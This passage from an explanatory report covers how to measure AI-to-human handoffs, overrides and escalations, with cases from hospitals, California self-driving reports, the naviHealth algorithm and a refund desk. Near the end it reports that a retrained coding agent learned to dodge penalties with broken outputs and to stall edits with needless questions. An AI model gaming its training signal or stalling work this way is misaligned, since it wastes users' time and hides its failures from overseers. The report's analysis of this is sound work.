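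Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the programming agent the specification as a file, so it no longer depends on a paraphrase. A refund desk could similarly copy amounts, dates and order numbers straight from its database into the note.

### From AI agents to people

All three experiments studied handoffs between AI agents. They still help identify what a note for a person should contain, because a person can't act on a fact that is missing from the note and unavailable elsewhere. But the effects would probably differ in size for people. In *Handoff Debt*, the full log added roughly 80,000 characters to what the second agent read, and the notes added fewer than 3,000. A person might need an hour to read the log, so the format that worked best for the agents could work worst for an employee with a customer waiting. People can also phone a colleague, or remember a similar case and become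 suspicious when a note calls an approval a formality.

Hospitals provide more direct evidence about notes that AI writes for people. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 1,600 records of emergency patients. The AI's notes scored 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for doctors' notes. Newer models may do better, but *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a later comparison of 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, also found omissions. Clinicians who didn't know who had written each summary rated the AI's about as correct as the doctors' but less complete.

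Ten physicians who gave feedback for *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* likewise reported missing information more often than invented information. But one invented detail was potentially dangerous, because the AI described a patient's "moderate" heart valve disease as "severe". None of these ratings measure whether the next doctor made a worse decision.

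### Structured handoffs between doctors

The best evidence that better handoffs prevent harm comes from doctors passing patients to other doctors, without AI. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied the I-PASS handoff programme at nine children's hospital units in the US and Canada. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the receiving doctor repeats the main points back.

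The researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then measured again at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the fall in errors. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes a general change in patients or record-keeping a less likely explanation. Errors fell clearly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much the note format alone helped.

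*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) was a follow-up in 32 hospitals that included adult medicine. The share of written handoffs with all five elements rose from 10% to 74%. Harm from poor handoffs fell by 47%, but this figure relies on reports from the junior doctors who took part in the programme. Several of the researchers also have a financial interest in a company that sells I-PASS training.

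Customer service software often lacks the read-back step. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three products, from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, that pass the conversation or a summary to an employee. It finds no evidence that the products check whether the employee has understood. A refund desk could ask the employee to write one line about what to do next, such as "Pay nothing until the payments team confirms the dispute." If the employee instead wrote "Refund $180 today", the software or a colleague could catch the misunderstanding before the refund was paid.

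### When a person hands work to an AI

Instructions to an AI can be just as incomplete. A supervisor might tell the refund agent to "sort this out like last time", although the agent has no record of last time. An employee might return a case to the agent without mentioning a voucher they promised by phone, and the agent would tell the customer that no voucher exists. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often intervened in an agent's work because the agent had misunderstood the task.

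*AppSci-Bench* tested whether models would ask for missing requirements. An AI model played a business customer who described the task broadly and gave details only when asked. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of the requirements, the most of any model, while people doing the same job obtained 83%. Only two people attempted each task, and they were allowed to use an AI coding assistant.

Some builds failed because the builder didn't ask the customer for necessary details. The researchers traced 25 failures to the format of the finished agent's answers, and in 19 of them the builder had never obtained the required field names from the customer. When the researchers gave two Claude models the full specification at the start, the main score rose by 6.8 to 19.8 percentage points. They didn't test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds, but the score rose in all four comparisons.

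Supervisors can help by writing down the goal, the limits and any earlier promises, even if the agent can ask questions. The agent may be unaware of a promise and so have no reason to ask about it.

### Measuring the quality of a handoff

These findings suggest five measures that work in either direction:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first useful action | Median time from acceptance to the first step that advances the case | A quick step may be wrong |
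| Questions asked again | Share of handoffs after which the receiver requests information already given | Some repeats are security checks |
| Work redone | Share of handoffs after which the receiver repeats a completed step | Rechecking doubtful work is sensible |
| Limits violated | Share of handoffs with a limit in force after which the receiver breaks it | The receiver may obey a limit by luck |
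| Returns to the sender | Share of handoffs that the receiver sends back for missing information | A return is better than a bad guess |

The choice of denominator matters most for violated limits. Suppose the desk makes 200 handoffs in a week, and 20 of them have a limit like the one on the coffee machine refund. If employees break the limit in 3 of those 20, the violation rate is 15%. Dividing by all 200 handoffs would give 1.5% and make the problem look minor.

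An auditor should also compare the notes with the original restrictions. If 9 of the 20 notes had described a firm limit as a suggestion, employees must still have obeyed the limit in at least 6 of those cases. Perhaps they already knew the rule, but a new colleague might not.

The desk could test a new note format by using it for a random half of handoffs and comparing all five measures between the two halves. It should also count the time employees spend writing the notes. If an employee spends three minutes on a note that saves a colleague two, the desk loses a minute on each case, although preventing one $180 double payment could make up for many such minutes.

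## What happens when override and escalation counts become targets?

The desk could also improve most of these figures without improving its handoffs. If managers rewarded employees for returning fewer cases, some employees would guess at missing information instead of asking for it. Override and escalation counts carry the same risk. The longest public test of an override measure took place in California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report how often the self-driving system was switched off.

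### Miles per disengagement

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads to report its disengagements each year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a switch out of self-driving mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies also had to describe where and why each one happened.

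Journalists and companies divided miles driven by disengagements and took a higher score to mean a better car. A company with 20 disengagements in 100,000 miles, for example, scored 5,000 miles per disengagement.

The scores were not comparable, partly because the companies drove on different roads. The article *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* points out that a mile in Palo Alto differs from a mile in San Francisco, and that a company testing on highways should have far fewer disengagements. The time of day matters too. The article also quotes an industry analyst who called the reports "utterly meaningless", and criticises the lack of a strict definition of when a driver should take over.

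A company with less cautious drivers could rank higher on miles per disengagement despite having more crashes. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each, and each meets ten situations that would end in a crash if nobody intervened. The first company's drivers take over 50 times, including in all ten of those situations. The second company's drivers take over 12 times, including in eight of the ten. The first company scores 2,000 miles per disengagement with no crashes, and the second scores 8,333 with two.

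A company that wanted a better score could choose easier roads or tell its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. A yearly total would not show whether any company had done so. The total also gave every event the same weight. In 2021, rounding errors shut down the self-driving system in a Pony.ai car, which hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Such a shutdown would count the same as a driver taking over early near roadworks.

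California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) gives the last annual figures, which cover December 2024 to November 2025. Nearly half of the 9 million miles were logged with no driver in the car. A driverless car has nobody to take over as a precaution, so a company's score could rise just because it removed its drivers. The reports also left out commercial service, although Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

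### What replaced the reports

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in new rules that it adopted on 28 April 2026. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it says that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report their miles, their crashes and three other kinds of event:

| Event | What counts | How the count could fall without safer cars |
|---|---|---|
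| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | The company decides that the car made a poor choice but did not malfunction |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Staff wait longer for the car to free itself |
| Hard braking in tests | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | The company tests on slower streets |

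These events are closer to danger or disruption than a precautionary takeover. All the rules except the one on hard braking also apply to commercial service. Until now, the DMV knew about stranded driverless cars only from social media and the news. A company must report how long each immobilised car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from its fleet were stuck at the same time.

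The definition of an immobilisation is narrow, though. Most of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco power cut would probably not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Another new rule requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. That should prevent a repeat of the 53-minute call, but a company could meet the rule and still take half an hour to move the car.

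The DMV says "stakeholders" asked for the system-failure measure to replace disengagements because reporting routine takeovers could be burdensome. That passage doesn't name the stakeholders, but the burden fell on the companies. The DMV also says the old rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, which is broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper. If the regulator described its own rule that broadly, companies may well have applied it in different ways.

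The case against the change is that the public has lost information, and even a flawed record may be better than none. Hawkins wrote in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that the reports were a reminder of "how little we have" to measure the cars' success. In the 2023–24 session, some California legislators sought more reporting through *AB3061*, which would have required disengagement reports from commercial cars too, but those cars were still exempt in February 2026.

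The DMV is right that the totals were useless for ranking companies. The descriptions were more useful, because a reader could follow one company's problems from year to year. Under the new rules, a company may not have to report it when a test driver takes over because a fully working car has misjudged a cyclist. That is an override of a wrong decision, the event an override measure most needs to include. There could also be a gap between the old reports and the new ones, because in January, California DMV's *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period* (2026) proposed a later start for the new reporting on test vehicles.

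### A forecast that staff had to match

In California, the pressure to have few overrides came from outside, through published scores. At the US company naviHealth, it reportedly came from managers.

naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays these plans a fixed amount per member, so they keep more of it when they approve less care. A stay in a skilled nursing facility is expensive. The average payment under the government's own plan was $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. naviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, uses an algorithm called nH Predict to forecast how many days a patient will need.

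Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth turned its algorithm's forecast of how long a patient would stay into a target. Case managers had to keep stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Employees who did not comply could lose their jobs, according to STAT's summary of the series in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

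Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter, for whom the algorithm forecast a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that number in asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage, two days before the company denied payment. For a stay of that length, 1% is about four hours. The 1% target was an overall one, so a manager could in principle let one patient stay longer if others left early, but it left little room for exceptions.

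An employee overrides this algorithm by letting a patient stay longer than forecast. If the company punishes employees for doing that, a low override rate shows only that they obeyed. The target also makes the forecast look accurate. A patient whose coverage ends on day 17, as forecast, will often leave that day, so the recorded stay will match the forecast to within a few hours, but nobody could tell from the records how long the patient should have stayed.

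The reporting led to a lawsuit, which was still at an early stage in late 2026. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued in November 2023 after paying for nearly a year of his care. A judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The court must determine whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as UnitedHealth's plan documents said they would.

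In March, a second judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence about the algorithm's purpose and how the company evaluated and paid the employees who recommended care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also records the company's objection that a request for the names of the algorithm's developers rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions. The judge put off deciding whether it is. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) shows that in September it extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others.

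### Why reversed denials don't give the error rate

Many articles about the case say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the number to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If patients appealed 200 of 100,000 denials, the company would have reversed about 180. We couldn't tell from those appeals how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

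Better data exist for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 19 insurers denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. For denials issued by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) put that insurer's rate at 99.7%. UnitedHealthcare has told the subcommittee that nH Predict does not decide admissions, so these figures don't measure the algorithm's accuracy.

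Appeal results don't measure the insurers' overall error rate. Out of every 100 denials, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between about 17% and 99% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 82 unchallenged denials were also mistakes.

People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases, or a relative with time to fill in forms, while some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal. An insurer might also reverse a correct denial because the doctor sent new documents, or because a dispute costs more than it is worth. Reversal rates also vary by type of care. In HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials of long-term hospital care. Those denials may have been correct more often, or different kinds of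 patients may have appealed.

A random sample avoids this problem. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and doctors reviewed 250 requests for care that insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. They estimated that 13% of such denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The two figures cover different years, and the second includes refused payments, but the gap shows how misleading appeals can be. Insurers denied 1.5 million requests in 2018, so a 13% error rate would mean about 195,000 wrong denials.

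An insurer can reduce reversals by making better decisions for everyone, or only for the people likely to appeal. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes meetings in December 2022 and January 2023 at which UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases that might lead to an appeal. They said the goal was to make the correct decision early, partly by collecting better medical information. The subcommittee's staff suspected that the effort may have targeted likely appeals rather than wrongful denials in general. The emails record only a discussion and don't show a working system, so we can't tell from them which reading is right.

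Suppose an insurer would wrongly deny care to 1,000 patients, 180 of whom would appeal. If it identifies those 180 and approves their care at the outset, its reversals fall to zero, but the other 820 patients still go without care.

### Customers who never reach a person

Companies that use chatbots often track containment, the share of customer contacts that never reach an employee. It is an attractive target because each contained chat saves an employee's time. But a chat counts as contained whether the chatbot solved the problem or the customer gave up. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that bank customers could get stuck in loops with a chatbot and be unable to reach a person.

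Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 chats in a month. It solves 600 and passes 300 to employees, and in the other 100 the customer gives up, so containment is 70%. The company then hides the "talk to a person" button behind two menus. The next month, the agent again solves 600 of 1,000 chats, but it passes only 150 to employees, and 250 customers give up. Containment rises to 85%, although the agent solved no more chats than before.

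Counting repeat contacts would catch some of these customers but miss those who go to their bank or to another shop. It would also miss dissatisfied customers who don't come back, like those at Alibaba who gave low ratings to chats that the agent finished alone.

A short formula shows why the hidden button works so well as a way to meet a target. Leaving aside unnecessary escalations, the number in the log is:

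recorded escalations = cases that need a person × share that reach one × share that staff record

Suppose 100 cases need a person, 80% reach one, and staff record 90% of those. The log contains 72 escalations, and 20 customers get no help. If managers ask for half as many escalations, the desk can get there in three ways:

| Change | Cases that need a person | Share that reach one | Share recorded | Escalations in the log | Customers left without help |
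|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 90% | 72 | 20 |
| Improve the agent | 50 | 80% | 90% | 36 | 10 |
| Hide the button | 100 | 40% | 90% | 36 | 60 |
| Record half as many as "general enquiry" | 100 | 80% | 45% | 36 | 20 |

Improving the agent may take months, while someone can move a button or rename a category in an afternoon. A manager under pressure to meet the target by the end of the quarter has good reason to choose a quick change. The manager may not intend to deceive anyone, since a simpler menu with no button can look like better design.

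In the other cases, the formula's middle factor corresponds to the readiness of a test car's driver to take over and the chance that a denied patient appeals. A company that lowers this factor reduces the count but leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

Setting a minimum override rate instead of a maximum would not help. If the refund desk required reviewers to override at least 5% of credits to prove they were paying attention, a reviewer could reach the quota by changing a $40 credit to $41 a few times a day. The log would show the same override rate for that reviewer as for a colleague who had caught real mistakes.

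## How can the records be used to improve the process?

Overrides made to meet a quota don't help anyone decide what to fix. Override and handoff records are more useful when a team uses them to choose a change and then to check whether it worked. Quality managers call this a plan-do-study-act cycle, and Mohammed, in *Statistical Process Control* (2024), compares it to forming and testing a scientific hypothesis. For overrides and handoffs, the cycle could have five steps:

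1. Group the events by task type, version of the AI and reason code.
2. Review a random sample of overrides, accepted cases and handoffs.
3. Assign a cause to each problem in the sample.
4. Change one thing.
5. Compare the results with those of a group that did not get the change.

Suppose Desk A starts by grouping its 50 weekly overrides by type of credit, and finds that reviewers made 35 of them on the 250 credits for damaged goods and 15 on the 750 simple ones. An audit then shows that the agent got 40 of the damaged-goods credits wrong (16%), but only 10 of the simple ones (1.3%). Reviewers caught 80% of the errors in each group, but three-quarters of the credits they read were simple ones, on which the agent made few errors.

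### Assigning a cause

The people who review the sample need to work out why each problem happened, because different causes need different repairs.

| Cause | What the sample might show | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent had every fact and misread one | Revise the prompt or change the model |
| Missing data | The agent didn't have the current price of a replacement lamp | Connect the price list |
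| Unclear policy | Two auditors disagree about the right credit | Rewrite the policy |
| Interface | Reviewers have to open a second window to see the photographs | Put the photographs beside the credit |
| Staffing | Reviewers miss more errors late in a shift | Add staff or shorten shifts |
| Escalation rule | Reviewers spend most of their time on credits that are nearly always right | Let the agent pay those credits alone |

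Singh and colleagues propose a similar list of reasons for clinicians' overrides. The clinician may know something that the software doesn't, disagree with it on the same facts, lack the time to act, have to follow a clinic rule, or lack the skill to carry out the advice. Only a disagreement on the same facts counts directly against the recommendation. They discard overrides for lack of time, while an override for lack of skill suggests that the clinician needs support. Because the records don't show the reason for an override, Singh and colleagues propose inferring it from patterns across many clinicians, but a small refund desk could ask the reviewer for the reason.

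Researchers went through most of this cycle at Alibaba's warehouses, where software tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021) reports that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they knew a better solution and sometimes because the instructions were too complicated. The researchers built a new algorithm that allowed for these departures and randomly assigned orders to the new or the old one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time instead of 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The time saving matters more, because workers who obeyed bad instructions would also switch less often.

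At Desk A, the sample points to two causes. The agent often lacked replacement prices for damaged goods, and the escalation rule sent every credit to a person. If the desk fixed both at once, it wouldn't know which change had helped, so it starts with the escalation rule.

The desk could use the old rule in some weeks and the new one in others, in random order. Splitting the credits at random, as Alibaba did with orders, would not work well here because the same reviewers would handle both halves, and a lighter workload would affect both.

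### Telling a real change from noise

Override rates vary from week to week even when nothing has changed. Mohammed illustrates this by writing the letter "a" seven times with the same hand. No two are identical, but the same process produced them all, so it would be a mistake to look for lessons in the best and worst. Another "a", written with the other hand, is plainly different and has a cause worth finding.

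A control chart helps to separate these two kinds of variation. The team plots the override rate each week, draws a line at the average, and adds limits three standard deviations above and below it. For a proportion, *Attribute Charts* gives the limits as:

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ n)

Here p̄ is the average override rate and n is the number of credits reviewed that week. The table shows the limits for desks of different sizes when the average rate is 5%.

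| Credits a week | Limits | Overrides within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9% to 7.1% | 30 to 70 |
| 200 | 0.4% to 9.6% | 1 to 19 |
| 50 | 0% to 14.2% | 0 to 7 |

At the largest desk, a rise from 50 overrides to 60 needs no explanation. If the underlying rate doubled to 10%, the chart would almost certainly show it the next week. The smallest desk's chart would have only about a 12% chance of showing the same doubling in any given week, so detecting it would take about eight weeks on average. A single week at that desk also couldn't show an improvement, because even zero overrides is within the chart's limits.

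A point outside the limits can be a false alarm. According to *Understanding SPC Charts*, about 3 in 1,000 points fall outside them by chance if the data follow a normal distribution. Teams can also look for runs, which reveal smaller changes. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart*, a guide from an Australian state health agency, recommends investigating seven points in a row on one side of the average, or five in a row that rise or fall. Minitab's *Assistant Binomial and Poisson Capability* requires nine on one side. Requiring fewer points detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms.

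Mohammed recommends having 20 to 25 data points before calculating limits, or about five months of weekly data. Until then, a team can plot its results around the median and look for runs. It should also recalculate the limits after a deliberate change. Even a clear signal doesn't show whether the agent, the reviewers or the mix of cases changed, so the desk would still need the separate tests described earlier.

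Small teams have a similar problem with comparison groups because they handle few cases. A desk would need about 430 credits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the override rate from 10% to 5%. At 50 credits a week, filling both groups would take about 17 weeks. A small team would probably learn more by carefully reading its few overrides each week, along with a sample of accepted credits.

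### When to send a case to a person

Desk A's new escalation rule should send a credit to a reviewer only if the review is likely to save more than it costs. Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong, L the loss from a wrong result and c the cost of a review. As before, h is the catch rate and f is the false-override rate.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is:

pL

If a person reviews the credit, the desk pays for the review, for the errors the reviewer misses, and for the correct credits the reviewer spoils:

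c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fL

The desk should send the credit to a person when the first amount is larger than the second. Rearranging gives:

p > (c/L + f) ÷ (h + f)

Suppose a review costs $4 and a wrong result costs $100, including complaints and lost customers. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and spoil 2% of correct credits, review saves money when the error rate is above (0.04 + 0.02) ÷ (0.80 + 0.02), or about 7.3%. Damaged-goods credits, with an error rate of 16%, should therefore go to a reviewer, while simple credits, at 1.3%, should not.

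Now suppose the reviewers are overloaded and catch only 30% of errors. The threshold rises to about 18.8%, so even damaged-goods credits no longer qualify for review. Reviewing 100 of them would still reduce the errors from 16 to about 13, but the desk would spend $400 to save $312. Sending more cases to staff who already miss most errors could make things worse, so a manager who is worried about errors would do better to hire more reviewers or send the current ones fewer cases.

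If reviewers are perfect, the threshold is c/L, which is 4% in this example. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for AI agents that must decide whether to act or ask a person.

The formula also assumes that all errors are equally serious. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. In its main scenario, the penalty for a missed warm day is 100 times the penalty for a review, and the penalty for a false alarm is 3 times the penalty for a review. If reviewers never make mistakes, a person should check a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance is above 33%. A refund desk could also set different review thresholds for refusals and payments.

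If there isn't enough time to review every case above the threshold, Yu and colleagues recommend starting with those where a review is expected to save the most, which aren't always the cases most likely to be wrong. With the $4 reviews above, checking a credit with a 5% chance of a $1,000 loss would save $17 on average, while checking one with a 16% chance of a $100 loss would save about $7.

### Finding the numbers

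The probability of an error is the hardest number to get. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that an AI's own confidence was an unreliable guide to it in eight language models. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it chose to escalate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini was well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%, but in particular situations its estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

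The researchers then trained one model to calculate the expected costs explicitly. It made almost perfect escalation decisions when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it used a made-up one, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. These aren't the newest models, but the result suggests supplying a measured error rate instead of using the model's own estimate. Desk A can supply the audited rates for each type of claim.

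A more elaborate estimate of risk can lead to worse decisions. Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of signal to predict when their river model was wrong. The combined estimate ranked the errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but decisions based on it had a higher loss, at 0.567 review units a day compared with 0.416 for decisions based on the model's confidence.

The loss from an error also depends on what a company decides to count. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation system where the cost of a review was the reviewer's pay for the time it took, and the cost of an error was the projected loss of business from customers who leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so even a perfect reviewer should see only outputs with more than about a 64% chance of being wrong. That threshold would be lower if the company also counted the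 harm to people who were threatened in a post or whose posts it wrongly removed.

The formula leaves out several other considerations:

- **Irreversible harm.** A 1% chance of losing $10,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100, but a small company might not survive the larger loss. No average adequately represents a patient's death.
- **Legal duties.** A law or contract may require a person to decide, however reliable the AI is.
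- **Delay.** A customer may wait an hour for a review that takes two minutes.
- **The effect of the rule on reviewers.** A lower threshold sends them more cases, which may reduce their catch rate. The desk should measure it again after each change.

### Proving that the AI can work alone

Desk A relied on a single audit when it decided that the agent could pay simple credits on its own. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, offer a stricter method for systems in which one AI model writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. The organisation must choose the minimum score and how many attempts the model gets before the task goes to a person.

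In a pilot before the system goes live, experts judge the answers it would have released. For each possible rule, the method calculates the chance that the experts would find so few errors if the true error rate were at the organisation's limit. If that chance is low enough, the rule passes. With a limit of 5% and only one rule to test, 45 correct answers in a row would be enough for 90% confidence. Testing many rules requires stronger evidence, because one of them might look good by luck. The method then chooses the passing rule that lets the AI complete the most tasks. If no rule passes, every task goes to a person.

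Cho and Sun prove that, with the chosen level of confidence, the error rate among released answers will not exceed the limit. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The models and their settings stay the same after the pilot.
- The pilot tasks are independent of each other and come from the same mix as later tasks.
- The experts' judgements define what counts as correct.

The method was tested on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit and 90% confidence. With 1,000 checked answers, nothing was approved in 27 of 30 simulated pilots, and the AI completed an average of 2.5% of tasks. With 5,000, it completed 24.17%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases. The extra checks provided enough evidence to let the AI work alone, but did not improve the AI itself. Under simpler rules that released an answer after several high scores in a row, the AI completed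 up to 87% of tasks, but every rule that let it complete more than 1.3% broke the error limit.

This guarantee is strong, but it requires a lot of checking. If checking an answer takes as long as doing the task, a team recovers the time spent on 5,000 checks only after about 20,700 further tasks. For a desk that handles 1,000 credits a week, that is almost five months, and a new version of the agent or a change in the mix of claims would require another pilot. On a harder set of questions, even 800 checks weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit. The tests also used the benchmark's answers instead of experts, and the researchers corrected its grading with the help of an AI tool, so the study doesn't show how consistently real experts would judge.

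The number of checks needed depends heavily on how far the AI's error rate is below the limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a system with an error rate 5 percentage points below the limit needed 600 checks to reach its automation target reliably, while one 1 point below needed 16,300. A more accurate model can therefore save expert time before it goes live.

### Choosing which part of a case to check

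A person may not need to review a whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide a decision into parts, let an AI assess all of them, and ask people about only a few. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one part is:

(relevance to the final decision)² × (variation in human judgement that the AI cannot predict)

An AI that always proposes $5 too little would score low on this measure, because the desk could correct every proposal by adding $5. One that proposes $40 for every broken item would score higher, because its proposals don't show which items deserve more.

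Tan and colleagues tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict the average score reviewers gave each paper. Predictions based only on GPT-5-mini's assessments were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as using human judgements on all ten (0.481).

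The method always chose the strength of the evidence, originality and significance, so a fixed list would have worked just as well on these papers. Choosing the aspects where people and the AI seemed most likely to disagree was clearly worse. A manager who sent reviewers wherever the override rate was highest might make the same mistake, because people can disagree often about things that hardly affect the result.

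No reviewers worked this way, though. Tan and colleagues used an AI model to extract the human judgements from old reviews, and tried to predict the scores in those same reviews. They acknowledge that this probably makes the results too optimistic. The method did slightly less well, but still well, when they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores. They make no claim about time saved, because a reviewer still has to read the paper.

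The method also never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. A rule based on past variation will miss rare but serious problems. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that people always judge certain "protected" factors, such as safety and legal compliance, and fully review a random share of cases. At the refund desk, a report that a lamp gave someone an electric shock should go to a person, whatever the agent's error rate.

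### Training the AI on overrides

Developers can also use overrides to train the AI. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used records of which suggestions programmers accepted to train the model that suggests their next edit. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If programmers had the same number of opportunities to use it, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

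Training an agent on these records is risky because overrides are a selected sample of the AI's work. At Desk B, reviewers overrode 30 wrong credits and 20 correct ones, and approved 170 wrong ones. An agent trained on those decisions would learn from 170 wrong credits labelled as correct and 20 correct ones labelled as wrong. It might get better at proposing credits that tired reviewers approve, but not at working out what customers are owed.

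Missing records can cause problems too. Cursor also retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. daily.dev's summary of the company's account lists modest improvements, such as a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. But Composer also learned to produce broken commands on hard tasks. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) explains that Cursor had filtered broken outputs out of the training data, so the agent wasn't penalized for them. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test and that each such trick amounts to a bug report, but a trick can only serve as a bug report if somebody notices it.

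Singh and colleagues add that if overrides lead software to drop a good recommendation, the mistake may be hard to detect. Clinicians can no longer accept or override the recommendation, so no new evidence can correct the error. The override rate falls, so the software appears to have improved even though some patients miss a treatment they need. They suggest giving more weight to skilled clinicians, but warn that this would amplify any bias those clinicians share. They also recommend occasionally showing recommendations the software has learned to suppress.

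Overrides also make a misleading test set. If a desk collects only the credits that its agent got wrong, the current agent will score zero, and almost any new version will look better. The new version could fix all 30 errors that Desk B's reviewers caught but get 100 credits wrong that the old one got right. A random sample of all credits, including accepted ones, is safer for both training and testing, once an independent person has judged each credit in it. The desk should keep the test cases out of the training data.

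### One desk before and after a change

Suppose Desk A tries its new escalation rule in alternating weeks and then adopts it. Under this rule, reviewers see only damaged-goods credits and a small audit sample of the rest. The table shows an average week of 1,000 credits under each rule, leaving out the audit.

| Measure | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits reviewed | Log | 1,000 | 250 |
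| AI error rate | Audit | 5% | 5% |
| Override rate | Log | 5% | 16% |
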